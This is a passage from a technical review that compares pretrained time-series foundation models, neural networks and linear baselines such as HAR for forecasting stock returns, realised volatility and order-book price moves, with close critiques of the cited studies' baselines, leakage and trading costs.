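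The remaining dispute is whether the market-timing model learned anything from its 12 months of training returns. Nagel's experiments are strong evidence that most of its performance came from a built-in rule that happened to suit the early decades. They don't exclude a smaller non-linear signal, which could explain why the large model added something to the linear strategy. New data will not settle the dispute soon, because a strategy with a true information ratio of 0.31 needs about 42 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with half that ratio needs more than 160.

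## Models pretrained on large collections of time series

The disputed market-timing model learned from 12 monthly returns at a time. Pretrained time-series models, also called time-series foundation models, learn from far more data. Developers train one large network on many series from different fields, such as electricity demand, web traffic and weather, and users then apply it to series that were not in its training data.

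Pretrained models do well on general forecasting tasks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists three that did better on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of series from many fields, than every statistical and neural baseline in the same table. None of the three was trained on the test series. Many of those series have seasonal patterns and trends, which daily returns mostly lack.

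### How Chronos and TimesFM forecast a return

Chronos, from Amazon, treats forecasting like predicting the next word in a text. It takes a window of $C$ past returns and divides each one by their average size,

$$s = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|x_i| .$$

It then sorts the scaled returns into bins covering values from −15 to 15. Each return's bin number becomes a token, the kind of discrete symbol that language models use for pieces of text. The released models have roughly 4,000 bins, so if returns average 1% in size, each bin is less than 0.01 percentage points wide. A transformer reads the tokens and gives each bin a probability of coming next. To get a single forecast, the user draws several bins at random from these probabilities, converts them back to returns and takes the average.

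TimesFM, from Google, keeps the returns as numbers. It cuts the window into patches of 32 days, and a small network turns each patch into a vector. A transformer then combines each vector with those of earlier patches, and a final layer outputs the next values directly. TimesFM is trained to minimise squared error, whereas Chronos is trained to put a high probability on the correct bin. A window of five returns is shorter than one patch, so TimesFM pads it with blanks.

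Researchers can use a pretrained model on financial data in three ways. *Zero-shot* use applies the released weights unchanged. *Fine-tuning* continues training the released weights on financial returns. The third way keeps only the model's design and trains it from random weights on financial data.

### Twenty-three years of daily US returns

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) compares all three. The November 2026 revision uses daily excess returns from 94 countries and regions between 1990 and 2023. In the main test, the models forecast the next day's return for about 3,000 US stocks a day from 2001 to 2023. The only input to each model is the stock's own returns over the previous 5, 21, 252 or 512 days. Rahimikia and colleagues refit or retrain the models each year on data up to that point, except for the zero-shot models, whose weights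 never change.

Each day, the trading rule forms a new, equally weighted portfolio by buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the 10% with the lowest. The table shows results with 512 days of input. R² is measured against a forecast of zero, and the Sharpe ratios are before costs. The last column shows the daily charge on the whole portfolio that would reduce its profit to zero, calculated from the annual returns.

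| Model | R² | Right direction | Gross Sharpe ratio | Break-even charge (basis points a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 | 18.6 |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 | 8.0 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 | – |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 | 14.6 |
| TimesFM, as released | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 | – |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 | – |
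| TimesFM, from scratch on US returns | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 | 12.0 |
| TimesFM, from scratch on a larger collection | −1.3% | 51.2% | 7.62 | 19.8 |

The released models did much worse with short windows. With five days of input, Chronos had an R² of −46.86% and a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. A ratio that negative means the rankings were informative but backwards. Rahimikia and colleagues think the model was extending recent moves, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse. Betting against its forecasts would have made money before costs, but nobody could have known that in advance.

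Fine-tuning didn't help. The best Sharpe ratio of any fine-tuned Chronos or TimesFM model, at any window length, was 0.07. But a Chronos model trained from scratch on the same US returns reached 5.42 with 46 million weights, compared with 710 million in the fine-tuned Chronos model in the table. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended fine-tuning settings without adjusting them, so those settings may explain the failure as much as the earlier training on other kinds of data does.

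The run that reached 7.62 used the same TimesFM design, with 20 million weights, but trained it on 1.7 billion observations, compared with 131 million in the US returns alone. The larger collection combines returns from around the world with monthly company characteristics, such as value and profitability measures. Each characteristic of each company is a separate series in training, but the model still forecasts from past returns only.

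The financial content of the characteristics can't be the main reason for the improvement. When Rahimikia and colleagues replaced them with the same amount of artificial data, made from random smooth, periodic and noisy patterns, the Sharpe ratio was still 7.07. Adding only foreign returns lowered the ratio from 3.61 to 3.30. The extra series may have acted as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting noise in the returns.

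Each of these Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.2 over 23 years, so the lead over CatBoost is probably not due to chance. But the lead comes from one of 80 combinations of model size, training data and window length, each trained with a single seed.

### Linear models and very small networks

Only the appendix shows whether the networks beat linear regression, because CatBoost, the benchmark in the main table, is not a linear model. With 512 days of input, four penalised linear regressions had gross Sharpe ratios of 4.69 to 4.82, and a regression on principal components had 3.90. All five beat Chronos as released. Chronos trained from scratch had a higher Sharpe ratio than all five, but only because its returns were steadier. The best linear model earned 45.1% a year before costs, compared with 36.8% for Chronos trained from scratch. The linear model could therefore absorb higher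 trading costs before losing money, 17.9 basis points a day compared with 14.6.

The ordinary neural networks did slightly worse than the penalised regressions, with Sharpe ratios of 4.45 and 4.32. Their squared errors were significantly higher than those of the best linear model, with Diebold–Mariano statistics of about 15 and 14. But these networks had one hidden layer with only 8 or 32 units, and Rahimikia and colleagues did not tune them. The comparison shows that a small, untuned network can lose to a linear model on past returns, but it is weak evidence about larger or better-tuned networks.

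### How a negative R² can go with a good ranking

Every model in the table has a negative R², including those with the highest Sharpe ratios. As in the market-timing dispute, forecasts on the wrong scale can sharply lower the R² without changing the profit, because the portfolio depends only on the stocks' ranking by forecast return.

Let $c$ be the correlation between forecasts and returns, and let $k$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns. If both average zero, then

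$$R^2 = 2ck-k^2 .$$

The best value of $k$ is $c$, which gives $R^2 = c^2$. With a correlation of 0.02, forecasts should therefore vary one fiftieth as much as returns, and the $R^2$ is at most 0.04%. Forecasts with the same correlation that vary a tenth as much as returns have an $R^2$ of −0.6%, close to that of Chronos trained from scratch.

Toto, another pretrained model in the study, is an extreme case, with an R² of −110.78% and a gross Sharpe ratio of 6.10 as released. The R² formula implies that its forecasts varied about as much as the returns. The forecasts were useless for predicting the size of returns, but they ranked the returns nearly as well as CatBoost's did.

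The correlation can also be very weak. If the stocks are equivalent to 1,000 independent bets a day, which is a guess, the earlier formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 for correctly scaled forecasts with an R² of only about 0.016%.

A change to a model can improve its R² but worsen its Sharpe ratio, or the reverse. When Rahimikia and colleagues lengthened the patches in a TimesFM model from 32 to 128 days, R² rose by 44.63 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66. Narrowing the range of bins in Chronos lowered R² by 5.63 percentage points and raised the Sharpe ratio by 1.29. A developer who tunes such a model on squared error may therefore choose one that ranks stocks less well.

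### Small companies and trading costs

Gross Sharpe ratios above 6 would be extraordinary for a real fund, and nearly all of this performance comes from small companies. Among the smallest quarter of stocks, CatBoost had a ratio of 12.69 and Chronos trained from scratch had 10.99. Among the largest quarter, CatBoost had 0.16 and Chronos had 0.82. Chronos also did better when stocks were weighted by market value, with a ratio of 1.04 against CatBoost's 0.32. Its advantage was therefore in the stocks that are cheapest to trade, although its gross return among the largest stocks was only about 3 basis points a day.

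Traders may not have been able to earn part of the small-company profit. A closing price can be the price at which a dealer buys or the higher price at which a dealer sells. If a stock closes at the higher price today and the lower one tomorrow, the data show a fall that nobody could have profited from by selling short. If a model bets on reversals, its measured profit includes these false gains every day. Rahimikia and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Nagel in which a simple daily reversal strategy, with no neural network, had a Sharpe ratio of 8.44, though over a different period and with different stocks.

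Rahimikia and colleagues account for trading costs by deducting a fixed charge each day on every position, including those carried over from the day before. A charge of 20 basis points amounts to 10 basis points per trade if the whole portfolio changes daily, because each position takes one trade to open and another to close. The charge overstates the cost when many positions stay the same.

With trading costs of 20 basis points, the Sharpe ratio falls from 6.39 to −0.47 for CatBoost, from 5.42 to −2.00 for Chronos trained from scratch, and from 7.62 to −0.07 for the best TimesFM run. At 40 basis points, every specification in the study's cost tables has a negative Sharpe ratio. When costs are lower for large companies than for small ones, the best TimesFM run has a ratio of 0.60 and CatBoost 0.16, while the best linear model roughly breaks even and Chronos trained from scratch loses money.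 A strategy that traded less often might keep more of its profit, but the study didn't test one.

### Moirai and TimesFM on five large stocks

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, asked whether someone with only one stock's history should use a pretrained model or train a network. They compared six pretrained models, used as released, with five networks trained separately on each stock. The models forecast daily returns over the next 20 business days for Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta, in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026.

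The pretrained models won eight of the ten comparisons, which covered simple and logarithmic returns for each stock. Moirai-2.0, a pretrained transformer from Salesforce, had the best average rank, 2.9, followed by TimesFM-2.5 with 3.1. The evidence that the pretrained models beat a forecast of zero was much weaker. Only two of the paper's ten Diebold–Mariano tests were significant, for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Alphabet. Both had p-values of 0.042, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for ten tests.

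Even the rankings are doubtful, because TimesFM and Chronos were probably tested on different days. TimesFM ranked first on Apple's logarithmic returns, with a mean absolute error of 1.04%, which was 2.9% worse than forecasting zero. Chronos had a larger error, 1.21%, but was 0.5% better than forecasting zero. For both comparisons to be correct, forecasting zero must have had an error of about 1.0% in the TimesFM test and 1.2% in the Chronos test.

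The gains on Alphabet have a similar problem. Chronos beat the zero forecast by 19% on simple returns and lost to it by 4% on logarithmic returns, although the two kinds of daily return are nearly identical. Moirai's 23% improvement would correspond to an R² of about 40% if errors were normally distributed. The results for AR(1), the linear baseline, are far more believable. It beat the zero forecast on four of the five stocks, but never by more than 0.5%.

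### FinCast without a naive baseline

If general-purpose pretraining works poorly for returns, an obvious alternative is to pretrain on financial data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained FinCast, a transformer with a billion weights, on 20 billion data points, more than three quarters of them financial. They tested it on 3,632 series of cryptocurrencies, exchange rates, stocks and futures, at intervals from one minute to one week, forecasting the next 10, 30 and 60 steps. They report that FinCast reduced mean squared error by 20% on average.

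That figure compares FinCast with the average of six other pretrained models, all versions of Chronos, TimesFM and the similar Time-MoE. Compared with the best of the six, the reduction was about 12%. In a second test, on US stock prices, FinCast's average error was 23% lower than that of five networks trained on those prices, but only 5% lower than the best network's. Neither test includes persistence, ARIMA or any linear model.

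The errors themselves suggest that persistence would have been a serious rival. On a random walk whose steps have variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error of persistence, averaged over the next $H$ steps, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{H+1}{2} ,$$

so it grows 5.5-fold between 10 and 60 steps. FinCast's error on daily stocks grew 4.8-fold and that of the smallest Chronos model 4.6-fold. This is roughly what forecasts close to the last price would produce, but it can't show whether FinCast was slightly better or slightly worse than that price.

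Zhu and colleagues also criticise rival models for producing flat lines, which they call "forecast collapse". But if prices follow a random walk, a flat line at the last price is the best forecast. A forecast that fluctuates like a real price has a larger expected error, even if it looks convincing on a chart.

### When pretraining data overlap the test period

A pretrained model's training data may contain the prices it is later tested on. Removing those series from the training data is not enough, because other series from the same dates carry much of the same information. For example, training on a technology index for 2020 gives a model information about Apple's returns that year. A clean test requires data from after the model's training ended.

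Zhu and colleagues kept their test series out of FinCast's training data and warn that rival models may have been trained on some of them, but they don't describe separating training and test data by date. In the US stock study, the last test year was 2023, before the release of Chronos and TimesFM, so training and test data could overlap in any of the test years. Overlap would normally help a model, so it can't easily explain why Chronos and TimesFM did badly as released, but it casts doubt on Toto's good result. The models that Rahimikia and colleagues trained from scratch avoid the problem because each was trained only on data from before its test period.

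Checking for leakage by comparing periods is difficult because markets can be easier to forecast in one period than another. Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2, a newer version that can read several related series together. They forecast seven technology stocks and ten US Treasury yields up to one or three months ahead. Accuracy was no worse after 2023 than before, which they take as evidence against leakage. But the study has no persistence baseline to measure whether the later period was easier to forecast.

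Their results suggest another kind of leak. Giving the model all ten yields together cut its error for the ten-year yield from 0.218 to 0.034 percentage points. That yield moves by about 0.05 points on a typical day, so an error of 0.034 over one to three months is not credible. The errors were also smallest for the seven- and ten-year yields and grew towards both the shortest and longest maturities. This pattern would appear if the model had received the future values of the other yields and estimated the missing one from those with similar maturities. Chronos-2 accepts known future values as inputs, although the paper doesn't describe supplying any.

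### A test on prices newer than the models

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) is the cleanest test so far. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data. Five pretrained models, including recent versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, forecast returns on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures over the next 5 to 120 minutes. Their input was either the last 400 one-minute prices or one of three transformed versions of the data. The main test used data from January 2025 to spring 2026. A second test used 39 days in September and October 2026, after every model had been released.

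None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market in the main test beat a forecast of no change, and neither did any of the 120 in the second test. The best combination had an average absolute error 0.7% larger than that of the no-change forecast. Ridge regression on the same transformed returns had errors within about 0.6% of the no-change forecast's in either direction, and no pretrained model beat it. The pretrained models did no better on years before their training ended, so overlap between their training data and the test period apparently did not help them.

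Other scores made the same forecasts look skilful. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast. Another score measures how well the order of the forecasts made at different times within a day matches the order of the returns that followed. On the actual futures data, a rule that always expects the price to return to its average scored +0.35 at 30 minutes. When Upadhyay gave the returns random signs, which removes any real predictability of direction, the rule still earned about 95% of that score. It did so because the lowest prices of any day tend to come before rises. If the price had kept falling, they would not have been the lowest.

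Upadhyay also tested Kronos, a model pretrained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices. In the main test, its daily forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 had a significant rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's returns. But trading on them earned $4,682 per contract, while holding the contract earned $13,587. In the later data, the correlation was −0.008 for the Nasdaq-100 and 0.228 for the S&P 500, so the signal was inconsistent.

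The study's detection test could still have missed a weak signal. Upadhyay created artificial price series in which each one-minute move had a 55% chance of going in the same direction as the last. Even a forecaster given this rule did not pass the test.

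## Volatility and order-book forecasts

If weak signal holds networks back on daily returns, they should do better on more predictable targets. These include the funding-related basis spreads in Bejarano and colleagues' benchmark, the size of tomorrow's price moves, and the next small price change in an order book (the list of orders waiting to trade).

### HAR, a linear model of volatility

Realised variance measures how much a price moved during day $t$. It is the sum of the squared returns within that day:

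$$RV_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{t,j}^2 .$$

A US trading day has $n = 78$ five-minute returns. Realised volatility is the square root of the realised variance, $RV_t$. Large moves cluster, so past volatility is a good guide to future volatility. In the 40 US stocks used in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026), the correlation between realised variance on successive days averages 0.60, and it is still 0.10 between days a month apart.

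The standard baseline is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Corsi proposed in 2009. It is a linear regression on the averages of the last day, week and month:

$$RV_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_d\,RV_t + \beta_w\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}RV_{t-i} + \beta_m\,\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=0}^{21}RV_{t-i} + \varepsilon_{t+1} .$$

These few coefficients describe how a day's influence fades over a month. For example, slopes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give the latest day a weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it 0.07, and each of the 17 days before those 0.01. Log-HAR is the same regression on logarithms, which limits the influence of extreme days and keeps every forecast positive.

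Researchers score these forecasts by squared error or by a loss called QLIKE. If $F$ is the variance forecast,

$$\mathrm{QLIKE} = \frac{RV}{F} - \log\frac{RV}{F} - 1 .$$

QLIKE penalises underestimating variance more heavily than overestimating it. A forecast of half the true variance has a loss of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for a forecast of twice the true variance.

Volatility is far more predictable than returns. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) forecast the logarithm of next-day variance for S&P 500 stocks, and HAR predicted about 43% of its variation. By the earlier formula, estimation error would reduce that by about three percentage points for a model with effectively 50 coefficients fitted to 1,000 days. That loss is small enough for a network's flexibility to be worthwhile if there are non-linear patterns to find.

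### Christensen and colleagues: gains from networks and from new predictors

In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022) forecast next-day realised variance for 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index. Their data cover 2001 to 2017, and they tested the models on the last 847 days. They first gave every model only HAR's three averages, then added nine predictors, including each stock's implied volatility (the volatility that option prices suggest), the VIX index of implied volatility for the S&P 500, and earnings announcements. The networks were tiny, with at most 30 hidden units. Christensen and colleagues re-estimated HAR during the test period but trained the networks only once, which put the networks at a disadvantage.

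The table shows squared error relative to HAR with its three usual inputs, averaged across stocks.

| Model | HAR's three inputs | Nine more predictors |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Log-HAR | 0.995 | 0.901 |
| Elastic net | 0.999 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 1.020 | 0.901 |
| Boosted trees | 1.054 | 0.962 |
| Networks | 0.954 to 0.990 | 0.885 to 0.944 |

With identical inputs, the networks' errors were 1% to 5% lower than HAR's. With the extra predictors, the best network's error was 11.5% lower than the original HAR's, and that of Log-HAR, a linear regression on logarithms, was 9.9% lower. Compared directly with Log-HAR, the network's error was only 1.7% lower on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra predictors, and Log-HAR could use them nearly as well as the network. The elastic net did almost as well without logarithms.

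The networks' gain over HAR was also smaller, at about 7%, on the most volatile tenth of days, when an accurate forecast matters most. The gain was larger for forecasts a week or a month ahead. Christensen and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the machine-learning forecasts' greater persistence, which suits a series whose shocks fade slowly.

### Audrino and Chassot: a HAR refitted every day

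In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) came to the opposite conclusion using 1,445 US stocks. They refitted HAR every day on the latest 630 days, but trained the machine-learning models only once for each stock, on data from 2016 to 2020, and used 2021 to choose their settings. Those models also received the previous 100 daily volatilities. The models forecast the logarithm of realised variance from January 2022 to November 2023. The table gives average losses across stocks.

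| Model | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| HAR, ordinary least squares | 0.425 | 0.333 |
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.432 | 0.314 |
| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.341 |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.350 |
| Boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.559 | 0.477 |

The network's squared error was 32% higher than ordinary HAR's. Adding the VIX lowered HAR's error to 0.419 and raised the network's to 0.568. Audrino and Chassot also estimated that an investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its risk constant would, after trading costs, give up about 0.42% of their wealth to use the weighted HAR's forecasts instead of the network's. In the journal version, *HARd to beat* (2026), Chassot and Audrino reach the same conclusion about machine learning.

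They argue that earlier studies favoured machine learning because those studies refitted HAR too rarely. Their lasso result counts against this. They fitted the lasso, a linear model, only once, yet its squared error was just 1.6% above HAR's. Going two years without refitting raised a linear model's error very little, so it is unlikely to explain the networks' 32% gap unless networks become outdated much faster. A more likely cause is that each network had 100 or more inputs and only about 1,250 days of one stock's history to learn from.

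Audrino and Chassot also found that HAR forecasts much less accurately when it is refitted every two or five days instead of daily. Outdated coefficients are unlikely to explain this, since five days of new data replace less than 1% of the 630 observations. The forecasts may also have used older inputs between refits. The study is good evidence that a network trained on one stock can forecast much less accurately than HAR, but weaker evidence about why.

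### Equal refitting, and an implausibly good ARFIMA

Kılıç (2026), in *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models*, compared forecasts of the S&P 500's realised volatility from 2006 to 2025. HAR and the networks used the same daily, weekly and monthly averages. Every model was updated once a year to avoid unequal refitting, and quarterly updates did not change the main ranking. The table shows squared errors for forecasts made with training data that grew over time.

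| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.167 | 0.246 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.261 |
| LSTM | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Markov-switching HAR | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| ARFIMA | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

HAR and the feed-forward network were about equally accurate one and five days ahead, and HAR was more accurate a month ahead. Kılıç also tested 40 individual stocks with additional predictors. One day ahead, the best machine-learning model had a lower squared error than HAR for only a fifth of the stocks, and the difference was not significant for any of them.

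Kılıç's main conclusion is that two other econometric models beat both HAR and machine learning. Markov-switching HAR lets some coefficients change between two hidden market states. ARFIMA extends ARIMA with fractional differencing, which lets old shocks fade very slowly. The reported errors for these two models are hard to believe because ARFIMA was as accurate a month ahead as a day ahead, and Markov-switching HAR forecast volatility five days ahead better than HAR forecast it for the next day.

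Leakage could explain the results for both ARFIMA and Markov-switching HAR. For example, the ARFIMA program may have started its month-ahead forecasts from the day before the target, and the Markov-switching program may have used the outcome itself to infer the hidden state. Kılıç says that the forecasts use only information available at the time. But when Brini tested ARFIMA on 40 stocks from the same database, its QLIKE rose from 0.200 one day ahead to 0.590 at 22 days, which was worse than Log-HAR's 0.538. The earlier version of Kılıç's paper, *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (2025), singled out another model, threshold HAR, which barely improved on HAR in the revision. The comparison between HAR and the networks seems sound, but the claim that ARFIMA and Markov-switching HAR are far better needs checking.

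### Pretrained models come close to Log-HAR

Brini tested whether pretrained models, which did poorly on returns, do better on volatility. The study used nine of them as released to forecast the realised volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures. Brini re-estimated the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days and gave most pretrained models the same 1,000 days as input.

Six of the nine models had a higher average QLIKE loss than Log-HAR at every horizon. TimesFM and Sundial roughly matched it one day ahead but not at longer horizons. Only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) beat it at every horizon, by 1.6% at one day, 1.1% at five days and 1.2% at 22 days. TTM, the smallest of the nine, is built from feed-forward layers and has fewer than a million weights. Lag-Llama, a transformer, had the highest one-day loss, 54% above Log-HAR's.

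Part of TTM's lead comes from QLIKE's heavier penalty for forecasts that are too low. Brini squares the models' volatility forecasts to get variances. The average of a squared quantity is larger than the square of its average, so even an ideal volatility forecast becomes a variance forecast that is too low. A model whose forecasts are slightly higher can therefore score better on QLIKE without following volatility more closely. When Brini corrected the level of every model's forecasts, TTM's advantage disappeared one and five days ahead but remained at 22 days. Even without the correction, that advantage was worth only a few hundredths of a percent of an investor's wealth a year before trading costs. Still, several pretrained models forecast volatility almost as well as a good linear model, whereas none beat a forecast of no change in Upadhyay's test on futures returns.

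### An LSTM that won on five assets

The clearest recent win for a network is in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026). An LSTM beat a HAR-style model on all five assets, with an average squared error of 0.265 compared with 0.305. Using an LSTM to correct the HAR-style model's errors raised the error to 0.359.

The linear baselines look too weak, though. The reported R² values imply an error of about 0.33 for a persistence forecast of volatility and 0.58 for a simple autoregression. An autoregression can reproduce a persistence forecast, so a well-fitted one that receives the latest value each day should not do so much worse. The paper also calls its scores "selected". If the selection used test errors, the best LSTM's score is partly luck.

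### Similar errors, different forecasts

Cortesi and colleagues examined whether models with the same error are interchangeable. They used S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2024, including companies that later left the index, and estimated each day's variance from its opening, high, low and closing prices. They trained a feed-forward network, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, each with three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights), and scored the forecasts on 564,795 test observations.

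The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model had the lowest error, at 0.567 of the target's variance. A linear regression on the past volatilities had an error of 0.575, and the 12 combinations of network and optimiser had average errors between 0.575 and 0.591. The best combination's error was 1.3% higher than HAR's. Most differences between the networks were not statistically significant.

Their individual forecasts differed much more than their scores. Cortesi and colleagues trained each design from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, and changed only the optimiser. The forecasts then differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7%. Two models can do this by being wrong in different places. If both have a squared error of $E^2$ and their forecasts differ by $d$ in root mean square, the average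 of the two forecasts has a squared error of

$$E^2-\frac{d^2}{4} .$$

With $d$ at 17% of $E$, averaging lowers the squared error by only 0.7%, which is not enough to catch up with HAR.

Models with nearly equal forecast errors can lead to different trading costs, so it is worth comparing their turnover as well. Cortesi and colleagues used volatility forecasts to build portfolios of the fifth of stocks predicted to be most volatile. Two feed-forward networks trained with different optimisers had similar gross Sharpe ratios, 0.420 and 0.411, but their portfolios had daily turnover of 16.3% and 10.5%. If trading costs five basis points of the amount traded, the first network's extra turnover would cost an investor about 0.7% of their capital a year. The test includes the years used for training, so it is better evidence of how differently the models trade than of what they would earn.

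### Predicting the next price move from the order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a quantity at a stated price. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in its order book. The highest price offered by a buyer is the best bid, $p_b$, and the lowest price asked by a seller is the best ask, $p_a$. The gap between them is the bid–ask spread, and the mid-price is their average:

$$p_{\mathrm{mid}} = \frac{p_a+p_b}{2} .$$

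*Bayesian Bilinear Neural Network for Predicting the Mid-price Dynamics* (2022) describes the usual task as predicting whether the mid-price will rise, fall or stay the same. The waiting orders can help predict this. Suppose 5,000 shares are waiting at the best bid and only 200 at the best ask. A small purchase uses up those 200 shares, the best ask moves to the next price, and the mid-price rises. A linear model can use this imbalance too, so it is an obvious baseline for a network.

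Ntakaris, Magris and colleagues (2017) released the first public dataset for the task, along with baseline results, in *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data*. The dataset has about four million samples, but they come from only five Nordic stocks over ten trading days. Samples taken moments apart share nearly the same orders, so the data is far less varied than its size suggests.

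*DeepLOB* (2018) introduced an influential convolutional network for order books. The paper describes the Nordic data as insufficient for testing a model's robustness, so it adds a year of data for five London stocks. It reports that accuracy held up across stocks during a three-month test and that the model could transfer to stocks outside its training data, which suggests that the model learned something general about order books. However, three months of results on a handful of liquid stocks are limited evidence that the pattern lasts.

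In *The LOB Recreation Model* (2021), a small convolutional network predicted the next mid-price move for Intel much more accurately from five price levels of the book than from the best bid and ask alone. This is direct evidence that richer inputs help, but it doesn't show whether networks beat linear models, because both sets of inputs were tested with the same kind of network. *Deep Learning Models Meet Financial Data Modalities* (2025) applied image-recognition methods to the order books of nine cryptocurrency futures, using data from three days in November 2024, which is too short a period to show how well a model performs as market conditions change.

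### Accuracy and the bid–ask spread

*DeepLOB*'s trading simulation assumed that every trade took place at the mid-price and ignored fees. Its authors used it to compare models, so it doesn't show that a trader could have made money. Someone who buys immediately pays the best ask, and someone who sells immediately receives the best bid. If the mid-price moves by $m$, the spread is $s$ and the forecast has the right direction with probability $q$, the expected profit from opening and closing a position is

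$$(2q-1)\,m-s .$$

At 70% accuracy, the move has to be more than 2.5 times the spread to cover it.

The next price move is often too small to cover the cost of trading. Suppose the best bid is $100.00 and the best ask is $100.01, and both then rise by one cent. A trader who predicted this perfectly would buy at $100.01 and sell at the new best bid, also $100.01, making no profit even before fees. Highly accurate forecasts of moves this small are therefore unprofitable for a trader who pays the spread, although forecasts of larger moves over a longer period might be profitable.

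Someone who has to trade anyway, such as a fund buying shares over a day, can still use a forecast to choose a better moment. A trader could also avoid paying the spread by placing limit orders, but would miss the predicted move if nobody filled them.

### Signal, inputs or data

Weak signal explains much of why networks predict returns poorly. Volatility has a strong signal, and carefully trained networks usually forecast it with errors within a few percent of HAR's. They haven't reliably beaten HAR, though, because a linear model using a few well-chosen averages of past volatility, or their logarithms, already captures most of the pattern.

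Even with data from hundreds of stocks over many years, Cortesi and colleagues' networks were slightly less accurate than the linear HAR model. The additional data may have kept them from performing as badly as Audrino and Chassot's networks, which each learned from a single stock.

Richer inputs best explain the gains that neural networks do show, but linear models share most of those gains. In Kılıç's S&P 500 test, extra predictors lowered the one-day squared error from 0.103 to 0.086 for the LSTM and from 0.093 to 0.086 for HAR, so the LSTM matched HAR but did not beat it. The same predictors raised the feed-forward network's error to 0.127. Networks are more promising for order-book forecasts, because order books combine a strong short-term signal with detailed inputs and many observations. A fair test would give a penalised linear model the same price levels and recent history as the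 network, then score both after deducting the bid-ask spread.

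## Tests of tuning, random seeds and repeated trials

Comparing a network with a linear model is fairer when both get the same inputs, but the result can still mislead if one model was tuned far more than the other or if the published figure is the best of many attempts.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, both models receive the same inputs, prepared in the same way. If the researcher rescales each window of prices for the network, they do the same for the regression. Both models get the same amount of tuning, such as the same number of settings tried, and are refitted equally often. The researcher chooses the settings on validation data and scores the selected models on the test data only once, because adjusting a model after seeing its test score turns the test data into validation data.

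The same number of trials searches some models' settings more thoroughly than others'. Ridge regression has one main setting, its penalty, and a handful of values can cover the useful range. A transformer may have eight settings that interact. If a researcher draws settings at random, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws lands in the best tenth of settings is $1-0.9^n$, which is 41% after five draws and reaches 95% after 29. Giving every model the same small number of trials therefore tends to favour simple models, while a very large number gives flexible models more chances to fit the validation data by luck.

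### 918 runs without a persistence forecast

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) compared nine models with equal tuning budgets. The models forecast the hourly closing prices of four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four stock indices over the next 4 and 24 hours, using past opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volume. Saidd ran five tuning trials per model at each horizon on one asset from each class, for a total of 270 runs. Saidd then fixed the settings and trained every model on all 12 assets at both horizons with three random seeds, for another 648 runs.

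ModernTCN, a convolutional network with wide filters, had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. DLinear, the only linear model, ranked fifth on average. The table shows the RMSE of five of the nine models for forecasts four hours ahead, divided by ModernTCN's RMSE.

| Model | Average rank | Bitcoin | Euro–dollar rate | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
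| PatchTST | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| DLinear | 5.0 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Autoformer | 7.8 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
| LSTM | 8.0 | 10.98 | 1.18 | 11.22 |

The study includes no persistence forecast or ARIMA model, so it can't show whether ModernTCN beat the last price. The errors suggest that its forecasts stayed close to that price. On a random walk, the RMSE of persistence is $\sqrt{5}$ times as large over 24 hours as over 4 hours, an increase of 124%. ModernTCN's RMSE rose by 121% or 122% on each of the three assets in the table. Across all models, the forecasts got the direction right 50.08% of the time.

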